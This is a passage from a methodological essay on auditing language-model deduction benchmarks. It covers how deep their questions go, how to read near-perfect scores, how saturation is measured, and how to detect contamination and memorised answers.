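At depth 5, the two systems have the same answer accuracy, but their proof accuracy differs by 21 points. A model can get a true/false answer right by guessing or despite a wrong step. A proof has to contain every fact and rule it depends on, so it has more room for error and is almost impossible to guess. Part of the decline in the table comes from RuleTaker's depth labels, because more of the shallow questions have no proof and their correct output is just "None". When Tafjord and colleagues put these questions in a separate row, ProofWriter's proof accuracy on the closed-world data still fell from 100% at depth 0 to 89.3% at depth 5.

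Models can rank differently on answers than on proofs. Tafjord and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model T5 on questions up to depth 3 and tested them at depth 5. The 11-billion-parameter model got 72.9% of the answers and 27.4% of the proofs right. The 770-million-parameter model got 92.3% of the answers but only 12.4% of the proofs right, so it would look better at deep reasoning if only answers were scored.

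Changing the questions can also reveal errors that a high score hides. Clark and colleagues took true statements and removed one sentence at a time from the text used to prove them. When every proof of a statement needed the missing sentence, the correct answer became "false". Their model had scored 99.4% on the original questions but changed its answer in only 81% of these cases.

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, however, Saparov and He (2023) concluded that answer accuracy was a good enough measure of reasoning. They translated the written reasoning of several GPT-3 models into logic and marked it by four standards. Answer accuracy agreed poorly with the strictest standard, which required every step of the reference proof, but well with the most lenient, which allowed models to skip or merge steps. These models were far from perfect, so the finding doesn't conflict with ProofWriter's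 results, where answers stopped being informative because nearly all of them were right. A model that skips obvious steps would fail under the strictest standard and pass under the most lenient, so a tester should choose one standard for proofs and keep it for the whole trend.

Checking proofs doesn't raise the depth limit either. A model that writes perfect five-step proofs is still right-censored at 5.

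### Limits that are easy to miss

Saparov and He built a new dataset for their study, PrOntoQA, whose questions are about invented categories. A text might say that every wumpus is an impus, every impus is a dumpus, dumpuses are not hot, and Alex is a wumpus. Working out whether Alex is hot takes three steps, which the paper calls hops. The generator arranges 3 to 10 categories in a single line, picks a random starting point and moves along the line for the required number of steps.

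It also adds a sentence about an unrelated category, such as "every yumpus is hot". Without this addition, a model could copy the answer from the only sentence that mentions heat. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, got almost every question right when the added sentence was missing.

PrOntoQA's released data stops at 4 to 5 hops, as Huang and colleagues found in 2026 when they wanted deeper questions. The number of hops is a setting, but the generator can't go further as it stands because it takes random walks through random categories and has only 17 category names. Even a line through all 17 would have 16 links. In *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (2023), Saparov, Pang and colleagues extended PrOntoQA to more kinds of inference and made depth adjustable, but they varied it only from 2 to 5.

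The "web of lies" task in BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used collection of difficult questions for language models, has a different problem. Its questions look like this: Ana tells the truth, Ben says Ana lies, Cleo says Ben tells the truth, Dev says Cleo lies, and Eli says Dev lies. Does Eli tell the truth? (No.) Huang and colleagues ran all 250 published questions through a solver and found that every one has exactly four steps.

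Because the 250 questions all have the same depth, a tester can't use them to measure how quickly accuracy falls as depth increases. Suppose a model scores 90%, or 80% after correction for guessing. Its 50% reliable depth is 16 if the steepness b of its accuracy curve is 1, but only about 6 if b is 3.

JustLogic, a more recent test of propositional logic, numbers its questions from 1 to 7 by counting all the inferences in a proof, including those on separate branches, which can make the test seem deeper than it is. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this count the proof size and reports that the longest chain is shorter than the proof size in 58.8% of the questions. Of the questions with size 7, only 21, or 2.1%, have a chain of seven steps. The strict depth limit is still 7, but with only 21 questions at that depth, the margin of error on a score of 50% is about ±21 percentage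 points.

### Why the limits are so low

None of these papers gives one decisive reason for stopping where it does, but they describe several constraints.

Deep proofs are rare in random theories. The D0 theories in ProofWriter are the closest thing to an unfiltered sample, because no theory is too shallow for depth-0 questions, and on average only one new conclusion follows from each. RuleTaker's method of discarding shallow theories therefore gets slower as the target depth rises. If one theory in 1,000 is deep enough, the generator discards about 999 for every one it keeps.

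Clark and colleagues also recorded every possible proof of each provable statement, so they could tell which sentences were necessary. Tafjord and colleagues did the same and note that this is feasible because the theories are small. Even so, some questions in D5 have more than 3,000 proofs.

Models of the time could read only short texts. RoBERTa and T5 took up to 512 tokens, and Clark and colleagues warn that larger theories would exceed this limit. One version of ProofWriter adds each conclusion to the text before looking for the next, and it sometimes exceeded the limit even on the existing theories. Later models could read more, but testers filled much of the space with worked examples. Saparov, Pang and colleagues put eight examples before most questions, and say they couldn't make the proofs more complex without using fewer examples.

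Finally, questions of up to five hops were hard enough for the models available in 2022, and Saparov and He deliberately kept PrOntoQA within those models' reach. The best of them, a version of InstructGPT, did well at one and three hops but fell to chance at five when the sentences came in the reverse order of the proof. (With real animal categories, it did no worse at five hops than at three, apparently because it could skip steps using facts learned in training.) Today's models answer nearly all such questions correctly.

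### How to audit a dataset

The first step in the audit is to count the questions at each depth. About 400 are enough to keep the margin of error within ±5 points, and RuleTaker has 2,003 test questions at depth 5. ParaRules is a version of RuleTaker in which crowdworkers rewrote the theories in more natural English. Only 142 of the 8,008 ParaRules test questions that Tafjord and colleagues used had depth 4, so the dataset's practical limit for measuring a trend is depth 3.

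If the generator is available, the tester should then try to generate much deeper questions than the published ones, say 10, 20 and 50 steps. The generator may reject the setting, run for hours without finding a suitable theory, or return questions that are shallower than requested, so having a "depth" or "hops" setting is little evidence of how deep the questions can go until someone has tried it. This check isn't always possible. Saparov, Pang and colleagues list ProofWriter's generation code as unavailable, so a tester would have to rewrite it from the description in its paper.

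The depth labels need checking too, both on the published questions and on any new ones. For simple if-then rules, a short program is enough. A statement in the text has depth 0, and any other provable statement s has the depth

depth(s) = 1 + min over rules that conclude s (max over the rule's conditions c of depth(c))

Taking the maximum selects the longest branch of a proof, and taking the minimum selects the shallowest proof. In practice, the program can apply all the rules in rounds, as RuleTaker's generator does, and record the round in which each statement first appears. It can apply a rule with a "not" in its conditions only after it has derived everything that could make the condition fail. Datasets that allow proof by contradiction or by cases need a more powerful solver and a fixed list of what counts as one step.

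The same solver can check the answers, which is worth doing even when a program wrote the questions. Tafjord and colleagues found three kinds of error in RuleTaker's theories with negation, including a bug that allowed a few theories with more than one consistent set of answers. They replaced the affected theories before releasing ProofWriter. The tester should also count the labels at each depth, since their proportions can change as questions get deeper.

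Even correctly labeled answers can be too easy to guess, so it helps to test some strategies that involve no reasoning. One might work on JustLogic. Its "uncertain" questions ask about a sentence on the same topic as the argument's conclusion, but the generator never chooses a sentence that the argument already uses. A model could therefore answer "uncertain" whenever the statement's wording doesn't appear in the text, and otherwise guess randomly between "true" and "false". If the three answers are equally common, this would score about 67% at every proof size, twice the official chance level of one third. The tester can measure the strategy's actual score in a few minutes, though that wouldn't show whether any model uses it.

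### Rebuilding PrOntoQA to depth 64

When an audit finds a low depth limit, the dataset's generator can sometimes be repaired. Huang and colleagues repaired PrOntoQA's generator by replacing the random categories with a chain of exactly k + 1 categories for a proof of k steps, and making the proof follow the whole chain. They also enlarged the vocabulary to 624 names and 274 adjectives. The original code still writes the sentences, adds the misleading ones and determines whether the question is negated, so the wording stays the same as in the old data.

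A separate solver then checked that every question had the correct answer, a proof of exactly k steps, no contradictions in its text, and a misleading sentence that suggested the wrong answer. The resulting dataset has 500 questions at each of the depths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64, with equal numbers of true and false answers. The new vocabulary would be large enough for chains of about 600 steps.

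Because the proofs don't branch, a depth-64 question is much smaller than a depth-22 question from ProLong. But the text still gets longer with every step, so the new questions don't separate depth from length. They also involve little search.

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025, on the questions without letting it write out its reasoning. Its average score across all eight depths was between 52% and 57%, both before and after the various kinds of training they tried. A model that solved every one-step question and guessed on all the others would score 56%, so this average is almost useless for judging how deep the model can go. When a test covers such a wide range of depths, only the scores at each depth are useful for measuring a trend.

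They also extended web of lies to 64 steps, using the original pool of 50 names. A chain of that length needs more than 50 people, so some names presumably repeat. Anyone who reuses these questions should first check whether the repeated names make any question ambiguous.

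## Reading scores from models that answer nearly everything correctly

An audit establishes how deep a test's questions go. If a model answers nearly all of the deepest ones correctly, its reliable depth is right-censored, and the score shows little about how far that depth exceeds the test's limit.

### What 97% at the deepest level implies

Suppose a model gets 97% of the questions right at depth 5, the deepest level of a test, and ignore guessing. Rearranging the S-shaped curve gives the reliable depth that this single score implies:

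d50 = d × (P / (1 − P))^(1/b)

With P = 0.97, the odds P / (1 − P) are 32.3. If b is 3, roughly the steepness of the ProLong averages, d50 is 5 × 32.3^(1/3), or about 16. If b is 2, d50 is about 28. If every step instead succeeds independently with the same probability, d50 is 5 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.97, or about 114.

Sampling error adds to this. A model that scores 97% on 300 questions has made nine errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 94.4% to 98.4%.

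| Assumption | 50% reliable depth | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Curve with b = 3 | 16 | 13 to 20 |
| Curve with b = 2 | 28 | 21 to 39 |
| Independent steps | 114 | 60 to 215 |

More questions at depth 5 would narrow the ranges in the last column, but the estimates in the three rows would still differ sevenfold. Shallower questions could in principle show which assumption is right, but the predicted accuracies there are very close. At depth 3, the curve with b = 3 predicts 99.3% and the assumption of independent steps predicts 98.2%, or about two errors versus five in 300 questions. The true reliable depth could also be lower than all three estimates, because the data don't rule out a sudden collapse in accuracy at depth 6.

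ProLong allows a rough check, because its questions continue past the point where models fail. Applied only to the four open-weight models' corrected score at depth 4 (95.6%), the three assumptions give reliable depths of about 11, 19 and 62. The measured depth was 9.3. The curve with b = 3 comes closest, but the comparison favors it because that value of b came from the same data. The independent-steps estimate of 62 is almost seven times the measured depth.

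METR's software tasks show the same sensitivity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) refits the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, using a range of reasonable curves. The 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold and the 80% horizon twofold. The variation was generally smaller for weaker models, whose failures constrain the curve.

In one of these experiments, the researcher changed every outcome on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The S-shaped curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real failures make it shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer tasks. On a deduction test, misreading a few depth-1 questions could raise a model's d50 in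 the same way.

One way to limit this effect is to let the curve start slightly below 100%. Another is to use the same slope for all models, which gave the best predictions on held-out tasks in METR's comparison. A tester with a right-censored model could similarly take b from models whose decline is visible. The result would still be an extrapolation that assumes accuracy falls the same way for new models as for old ones.

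### Easy questions and wrong labels

A single score for a whole test hides changes at its deepest level. In RuleTaker's deepest test set, 53% of the questions are at depths 0 and 1, and only 10% are at depth 5. A model that improved from 50% to 100% at depth 5, with no change elsewhere, would gain about five points overall. The model that Clark and colleagues trained to depth 2 scored 83.9% on the whole set but only 37.2% at depth 5.

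Wrong labels cause a different problem by setting a ceiling below 100%. If a share e of the labels on a true/false test are wrong, a model whose true accuracy is a will score

P = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A perfect model therefore scores 1 − e. In the example above, if 2% of the labels were wrong, a score of 97% would mean a true accuracy of 99.0%. The estimate from independent steps would rise from 114 to about 330, and the estimate with b = 3 from 16 to 23. When scores are this high, a few wrong labels can change the estimates more than real differences between models do.

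Error rates of this size occur in practice. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) left out 22 of the 204 questions in the validation set of FOLIO, a logic test written by experts, because earlier researchers had found faults in them. Some of the faults were mismatches between the label and the logical formulas, and others were formatting errors that wouldn't affect the answer. Tests with solver-generated labels should have fewer wrong ones, though RuleTaker's mistakes with negation show that these labels can still be wrong.

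Repeated runs help find bad questions. A model that reasons correctly will miss a mislabelled question every time, whereas random slips will make it miss a question only on some attempts. But consistent failure doesn't prove that a label is wrong. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Questions that several strong models miss every time are the ones to check by hand.

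### Scores on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter since 2023

When scores are near perfect, the trend over time can also depend mostly on the prompt. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested three leading models from each of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on PrOntoQA, using up to six prompts. They generated 300 true/false questions, 100 each at one, two and three steps, and made them harder by adding false statements about the world and irrelevant sentences. The table gives the best score in each period.

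| Models from | Plain prompt | Best of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 83% (GPT-4) | 98.7% (GPT-4) |
| September 2024 | 93.3% (GPT-4o) | 98.3% (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| June 2025 | 98.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 100% (o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The error rate falls from 17% to about 1% with the plain prompt, but with the best prompt it was already about 1% at the start.

The amount of written reasoning explains much of the difference. Given the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 83% and wrote about two tokens, usually just "True" or "False", while OpenAI's o3 scored 96.7% and wrote about 890. These scores therefore compare a direct answer with written reasoning. GPT-4 reached 98.7% when the prompt told it to start from the question and work backwards to the facts, which took about 250 tokens. McGinness and Baumgartner similarly attribute most of the improvement in the first nine months to models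 that had begun to reason step by step without being asked.

Writing out more reasoning did not always improve scores. When the prompt only asked GPT-4 to think step by step, its score dropped to 75%. Using the same prompt for every model therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a prompt can suit one model and hurt another.

The remaining difference between GPT-4 and o3 is too small to interpret. GPT-4 made four errors on 300 questions with its best prompt. o3 made none on 289 questions with one prompt and none on 123 with another. Its totals are lower because of technical failures and resource limits. We could not use even a clear difference to compare the models' depth beyond three steps, because both models' reliable depths are right-censored there. All nine models are now well behind the frontier.

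In November 2026, Canoğlu and Qara published scores for five newer models, mostly small or inexpensive. They used 200 five-step questions from PrOntoQA and 225 questions from the open-world version of ProofWriter, 45 at each depth from 1 to 5. They tested the models alone and in several systems that pair a model with an automated theorem prover. In the table, "alone" means the prompt asked only for the answer, though the models' built-in reasoning stayed on at fixed settings. "With prover" is the best score among the paired systems.

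| Model | PrOntoQA, alone | PrOntoQA, with prover | ProofWriter, alone | ProofWriter, with prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 89.8% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.0% | 100% | 53.3% | 97.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 100% | 83.6% | 98.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 92.9% | 98.2% |

Even without a prover, every model except Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answers nearly all PrOntoQA questions correctly, and Flash-Lite reached 98% when the prompt asked for short written reasoning. On ProofWriter, only the systems with a prover score close to 100% with every model.

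The scores with a prover don't belong in a reasoning-depth trend. In the simplest of these systems, the model translates the text into logical formulas and the prover does all the deduction. The prover can easily handle longer chains of simple rules, so the score depends on the translation, which gets harder with more sentences or less regular wording. McGinness and Baumgartner got 100% on their PrOntoQA questions by pairing a solver with Gemma 3 12B, a model small enough for a home computer, but this doesn't show that Gemma reasons as deeply as o3.

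The lower ProofWriter scores are more informative, but limited reasoning depth isn't their only possible cause. Canoğlu and Qara also had the models write out proofs, and pooled the results from ProofWriter, FOLIO and a third test, ProverQA. When the correct answer was "true" or "false", the models wrongly answered "uncertain" 27–31% of the time and gave the opposite answer less than 3% of the time. They made the "uncertain" error more often on deeper proofs. True/false questions, like PrOntoQA's, rule out this error because "uncertain" isn't an option.

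ProverQA's hard questions take 6 to 9 steps, and the five models alone scored between 49% and 76% on them. When a prover did all the deduction, scores were still only 68–75%, even though nine steps are trivial for a prover. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in translating the text into logic, so the scores don't show that 6 to 9 steps is where depth begins to cause failures.

### How common saturation is

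Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text-based tests of language models. They call a test saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test seems to allow. They use the term stagnation when the scores are bunched well below that ceiling, because a better model could still score clearly higher.

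Their saturation index compares the best score, s1, with the fifth-best, s5, on a test of n questions:

SE = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / √n]

S = exp(−((s1 − s5) / SE)²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the estimated noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large by comparison. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests had high or very high saturation.

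The formula divides by √n, whereas the usual standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n to stop very large tests from dominating the results, but it makes the noise look much greater than it is. Suppose the best model scores 97% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 93%. The index is 0.71, so the test counts as highly saturated. With n in place of √n, the gap is 2.6 standard errors and the index is 0.001, which falls in the lowest of the five categories. When the researchers made this change for all 60 tests, the ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category. The figure of 29 is therefore quite sensitive to this choice.

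The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It would be high even for five models that all scored around 40%.

A joint statistical model found that age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older and smaller tests more saturated. The result for size is partly built in, because the index is calculated using test size, n. The share of saturated tests rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, but this simple trend was not statistically significant.

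Keeping test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on it. But only four of the 60 tests were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of private tests that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%, so privacy could help a lot or not at all. Fully synthetic tests, the category closest to generated deduction problems, had low saturation, but they were also recent, which may explain it.

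*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) used a simpler definition, counting a test as saturated once any model scored at least 80%. Of the 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, 27 were saturated by this definition. The paper also found that developers tend to stop reporting a test after their models do well on it, so a series built from published scores may end just as the models reach the top of the scale.

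For a depth trend, a test can still measure a model if the model's corrected accuracy drops from above the chosen level to below it within the depths the test covers, so neither definition quite fits. ProofWriter can measure Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answering alone, but five-step PrOntoQA can't measure GPT-5 Nano. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that a test remains useful when only the top two or three models score above 95%, because it still separates the rest. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a tester needs to measure the top models to extend a trend.

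### What the remedies measure

The safest way to report 97% at depth 5 is "50% reliable depth above 5". This keeps the same measure and requires no fitted curve, only the assumption that accuracy doesn't rise again at greater depths. However, two models with very different abilities may get the same entry. The entry also has to stay marked as a lower bound, because treating it as a measured value would distort the trend's slope. METR described even its expanded set of software tasks as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A depth series could carry a similar warning at the last depth with enough questions.

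Scoring each depth separately also keeps the quantity the same, and it stops easy questions from diluting the score. It is close to Akhtar and colleagues' advice to report results for subgroups of questions. It needs a larger test, because 45 questions at one depth give a margin of error of about ±15 points on a score of 50%. It also can't help once the deepest level is saturated.

**Requiring higher reliability.** A stricter level moves the reliable depth back towards the range that the test covers. For the model with 97% at depth 5, the estimates are:

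| Assumption | 50% level | 80% level | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with b = 3 | 16 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Curve with b = 2 | 28 | 14 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Independent steps | 114 | 37 | 8.4 | 1.7 |

The choice of curve matters less when the level is closer to the observed score. At the 99% level, all three estimates fall within the depths the test covers, so a tester could measure the value directly instead of extrapolating. The order of the rows also reverses. A model that makes occasional slips at every length can have a very high 50% depth and a low 99% depth, so the stricter level measures how rarely a model slips more than how well it can follow long proofs.

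METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon on software tasks would take about 300 highly diverse examples in each range of difficulty, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. With more faulty tasks, the highest possible score might be 98%, and every model would then get a 99% horizon of zero. Telling a model with 99% accuracy from one with 98% would take about 2,300 questions per model at each depth. A procedural generator can easily supply that many, but they would share the same few sentence patterns and might never include the kind a model gets wrong.

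It's also unclear whether the trend would look the same. METR expects it to, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But both come from the same two-parameter curve, and METR acknowledges that the two estimates are not fully independent. The 95% level seems a better compromise for most deduction tests, provided the tester has checked the labels.

**Scoring whole proofs.** As with PRover and ProofWriter, scoring proofs can separate models that get similar scores on final answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* compares three models from 2025. On MATH-500, a set of math problems scored by final answer, GPT-4.1 got 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 got 91.5%. On a task that required formal proofs, GPT-4.1 got 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% and DeepSeek 3.1 got 49%. The two tests also used different problems,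 so the wider spread isn't due to proof scoring alone.

The resulting depth is how deep a model can go and still write an acceptable proof, so it depends on what counts as acceptable. GPT-4 answered 98.7% of McGinness and Baumgartner's questions correctly when prompted to work backwards. Of the correct responses, 96% contained every required step, but only 46% had the steps in the requested order. The 46% mostly measures how well the model followed instructions. Writing proofs in a formal language requires another skill, since a model may find the right argument but write it down incorrectly.

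Proofs can also show how far a model got before it failed. A prover accepted 93% of the individual steps that Canoğlu and Qara's models wrote on the three tests with an "uncertain" option. On ProverQA, when the models wrongly answered "uncertain", their chains of steps were mostly valid but about half as long as the successful ones. A tester could record the depth of the valid part to distinguish a model that stops one step short from one that makes no valid first step.

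**Forbidding written reasoning** greatly lowers scores, but it changes what is measured to the number of dependent steps a model can complete internally before it answers. Most recent measurements use general-knowledge questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which some person died. Each link, or hop, in such a question requires the model to recall a fact as well as use the previous result.

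Recall and reasoning are hard to separate in these scores. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts they had learned separately, but they often succeeded when one of the facts was real, or when the two had appeared together in training or in the prompt. A model's failure to combine two facts may therefore reflect how it stored them.

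Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions on which always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% right at two hops and 3.9% at three, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Saturated tests no longer show differences this large between models. Linear interpolation puts Gemini 3 Pro's 50% reliable depth at about 2.4 hops. At four hops, every model scored at or near chance.

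The scores still depend on the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18% when the question wasn't followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which add no information but give the model extra computation before it answers. Greenblatt also had to use a workaround to stop the model from reasoning, because its normal interface doesn't let users turn reasoning off.

Another experiment comes closer to deduction from stated facts. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts needed, so it only had to look up one entry after another. When the question and tables were repeated, it answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Its 50% reliable depth on this task was therefore above 4 and again right-censored.

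By September 2026, the range had moved further. Subramani tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with 24 handwritten prompts, running each prompt at least 20 times and checking that the models reported no reasoning tokens. In one group of questions, the model had to work out which inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. When the question named the city, Belgrade, Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When it instead described the city as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. Astra's score fell to 20% when the question also replaced the Danube's name with a description, the longest river through Einstein's birthplace.

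Subramani informally estimates, from a small set of questions, that Astra's limit is roughly four to five hops and Sol's is two to three. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Subramani suspects that the jump is partly due to Astra's looped design, which passes information through some layers more than once before producing a token. If so, a series of scores measured without written reasoning would partly track changes in how much computation models do per token, and a jump in those scores would not necessarily mean that models can write longer correct proofs.

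## Testing for contamination and memorised answers

If a model was trained on a test's questions, it can recall the answer to a five-step question as easily as the answer to a one-step question. Memorised answers therefore help most at the depths where the model would otherwise fail, and those depths determine its reliable depth.

### Three kinds of contamination

The training data may contain an exact copy of a test question with its answer, in which case the model only has to recognise the text. It may also contain a reworded copy, such as the earlier question about the dusty lamp with a vase in place of the lamp and the sentences in a different order. Matching the two versions is still a single act of recognition, however many rules the proof needs.

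Finally, the training data may contain many questions of the same kind but none from the test. A model can learn from them which combinations of rules usually go with the answer "true", or treat a common sequence of rules as if it were a single rule. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate this with math problems. After three examples of a type, a model may still have to reason through the next one step by step, but after 10,000 it may only be completing a familiar pattern. They call this task contamination, to distinguish it from contamination by copies or near-copies of the test questions.

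Training on similar questions is harder to judge than copying because it can also improve a model's reasoning. A procedural generator makes such training easy, and most of the methods below can't detect it.

### How memorised questions change the depth curve

If a model has memorised a share m of the questions at some depth and would otherwise have an accuracy of P there, its observed accuracy is

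O = m + (1 − m)P

The formula is the same before and after the correction for guessing. Here is an example in which the model has memorised 30% of the questions at every depth:

| Depth | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 85% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 79% |
| 4 | 55% | 68.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 58% |

True accuracy falls to 50% at a depth of about 4.3, but observed accuracy is still 58% at depth 5. If the test stops there, the model's 50% reliable depth appears to be right-censored. The 80% reliable depth changes less, from 2.3 to 2.9. If true accuracy kept falling by 15 points per level, observed accuracy would reach 50% at a depth of about 5.8. If half the questions were memorised, observed accuracy would not drop below 50% at any depth.

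Contamination can also make reasoning depth appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose two models released a year apart both have the true accuracies in the table, but only the newer one has seen the questions. On a test with enough depth, their reliable depths would appear to be 4.3 and 5.8, which implies a doubling time of about 29 months.

If the tester has new questions of equal difficulty, and the model's accuracy on them is F, the memorised share is

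m = (O − F) / (1 − F)

In the example, the gap between old and new questions is 1.5 points at depth 1 and 18 points at depth 5. With 400 old and 400 new questions at each depth, the margin of error on the gap is about ±3 points at depth 1 and ±7 at depth 5. The tester would miss the contamination at depth 1 but easily find it at depth 5, so it makes sense to look for memorised answers at depths where the model often fails.

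### Searching for copies

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test's text. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) write in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers often remove documents that share long sequences of words with a test. Some also look for reworded copies by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning.

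Outside testers can rarely search a model's training data for test questions because few developers publish that data. A search for identical wording also misses paraphrases, and it can raise false alarms on generated deduction questions, since a sentence like "every wumpus is an impus" may occur in many different problems. Even a real copy doesn't always inflate the score. The published training data for the Llemma models contained a few questions from GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school math, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign that this had helped the models.

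### Completing a question from its first part

A tester without access to the training data can show the model the beginning of a question and check whether it produces the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024, and with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models the first 60% of each question and counted exact completions:

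| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen can't have worked out most of these answers, because it didn't have all the information. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model's release, its accuracy on incomplete questions was 2%.

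The contamination also affected research on training. Earlier studies had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. On these, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They conclude that the random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The arithmetic problems are quite different from MATH-500, so this comparison alone wouldn't prove their conclusion, but together with the completion results it is convincing.

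The new problems also gave a more ordinary depth curve. Wu and colleagues made 1,000 at each length from 1 to 20 steps. With the models' standard chat format, accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps rose.

Some questions have endings that are easy to guess, so the test needs a comparison with questions the model can't have seen. Given the first 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, and Llama completed 3. Guessing is less of a problem in deduction tests with randomly generated rules, because the first half of the text doesn't determine which rules come next. However, a true/false answer to an incomplete question is weak evidence, since guessing gets half right.

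A model can fail the completion test and still be contaminated. Its training data may contain only a reworded copy of the question, or the model may have memorised the answer without being able to reproduce the question. Chat training can also make a model respond to a fragment instead of continuing it.

### Writing new questions that match the old ones

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested for memorised answers by building GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitate GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models, aiming for the same number of steps as the originals. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers then dropped some so that the answers would be about as large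 as those in GSM8K.

Tests with people and older models also suggested that the new GSM1k problems weren't harder than those in GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

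In mid-2024, some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families had gaps at almost every model size. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved just over half of the new problems. By the formula above, its gap would be explained if it had memorised about one question in eight, so most of its score came from problems it could solve without memorised answers.

The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or that the models may have become good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination.

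A strong model can have a small gap even if it has memorised some answers. If it solves 95% of new questions, memorising 30% of the old ones raises its score by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error for tests of this size. This is mostly not a problem for measuring a trend, because memorisation barely changes the score. But the same model could have a large gap on deeper questions, so a small gap on GSM1k doesn't rule out contamination at the depths where the model begins to fail.

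Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models with larger gaps assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, as they should if they had memorised it. The rank correlation was 0.36, so memorisation is probably only part of the explanation. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but didn't assign the text an especially high probability. It had been trained with automatically generated feedback on solution steps, which may have given it information about how to solve GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. Developers may also have trained on similar questions, or released whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K.

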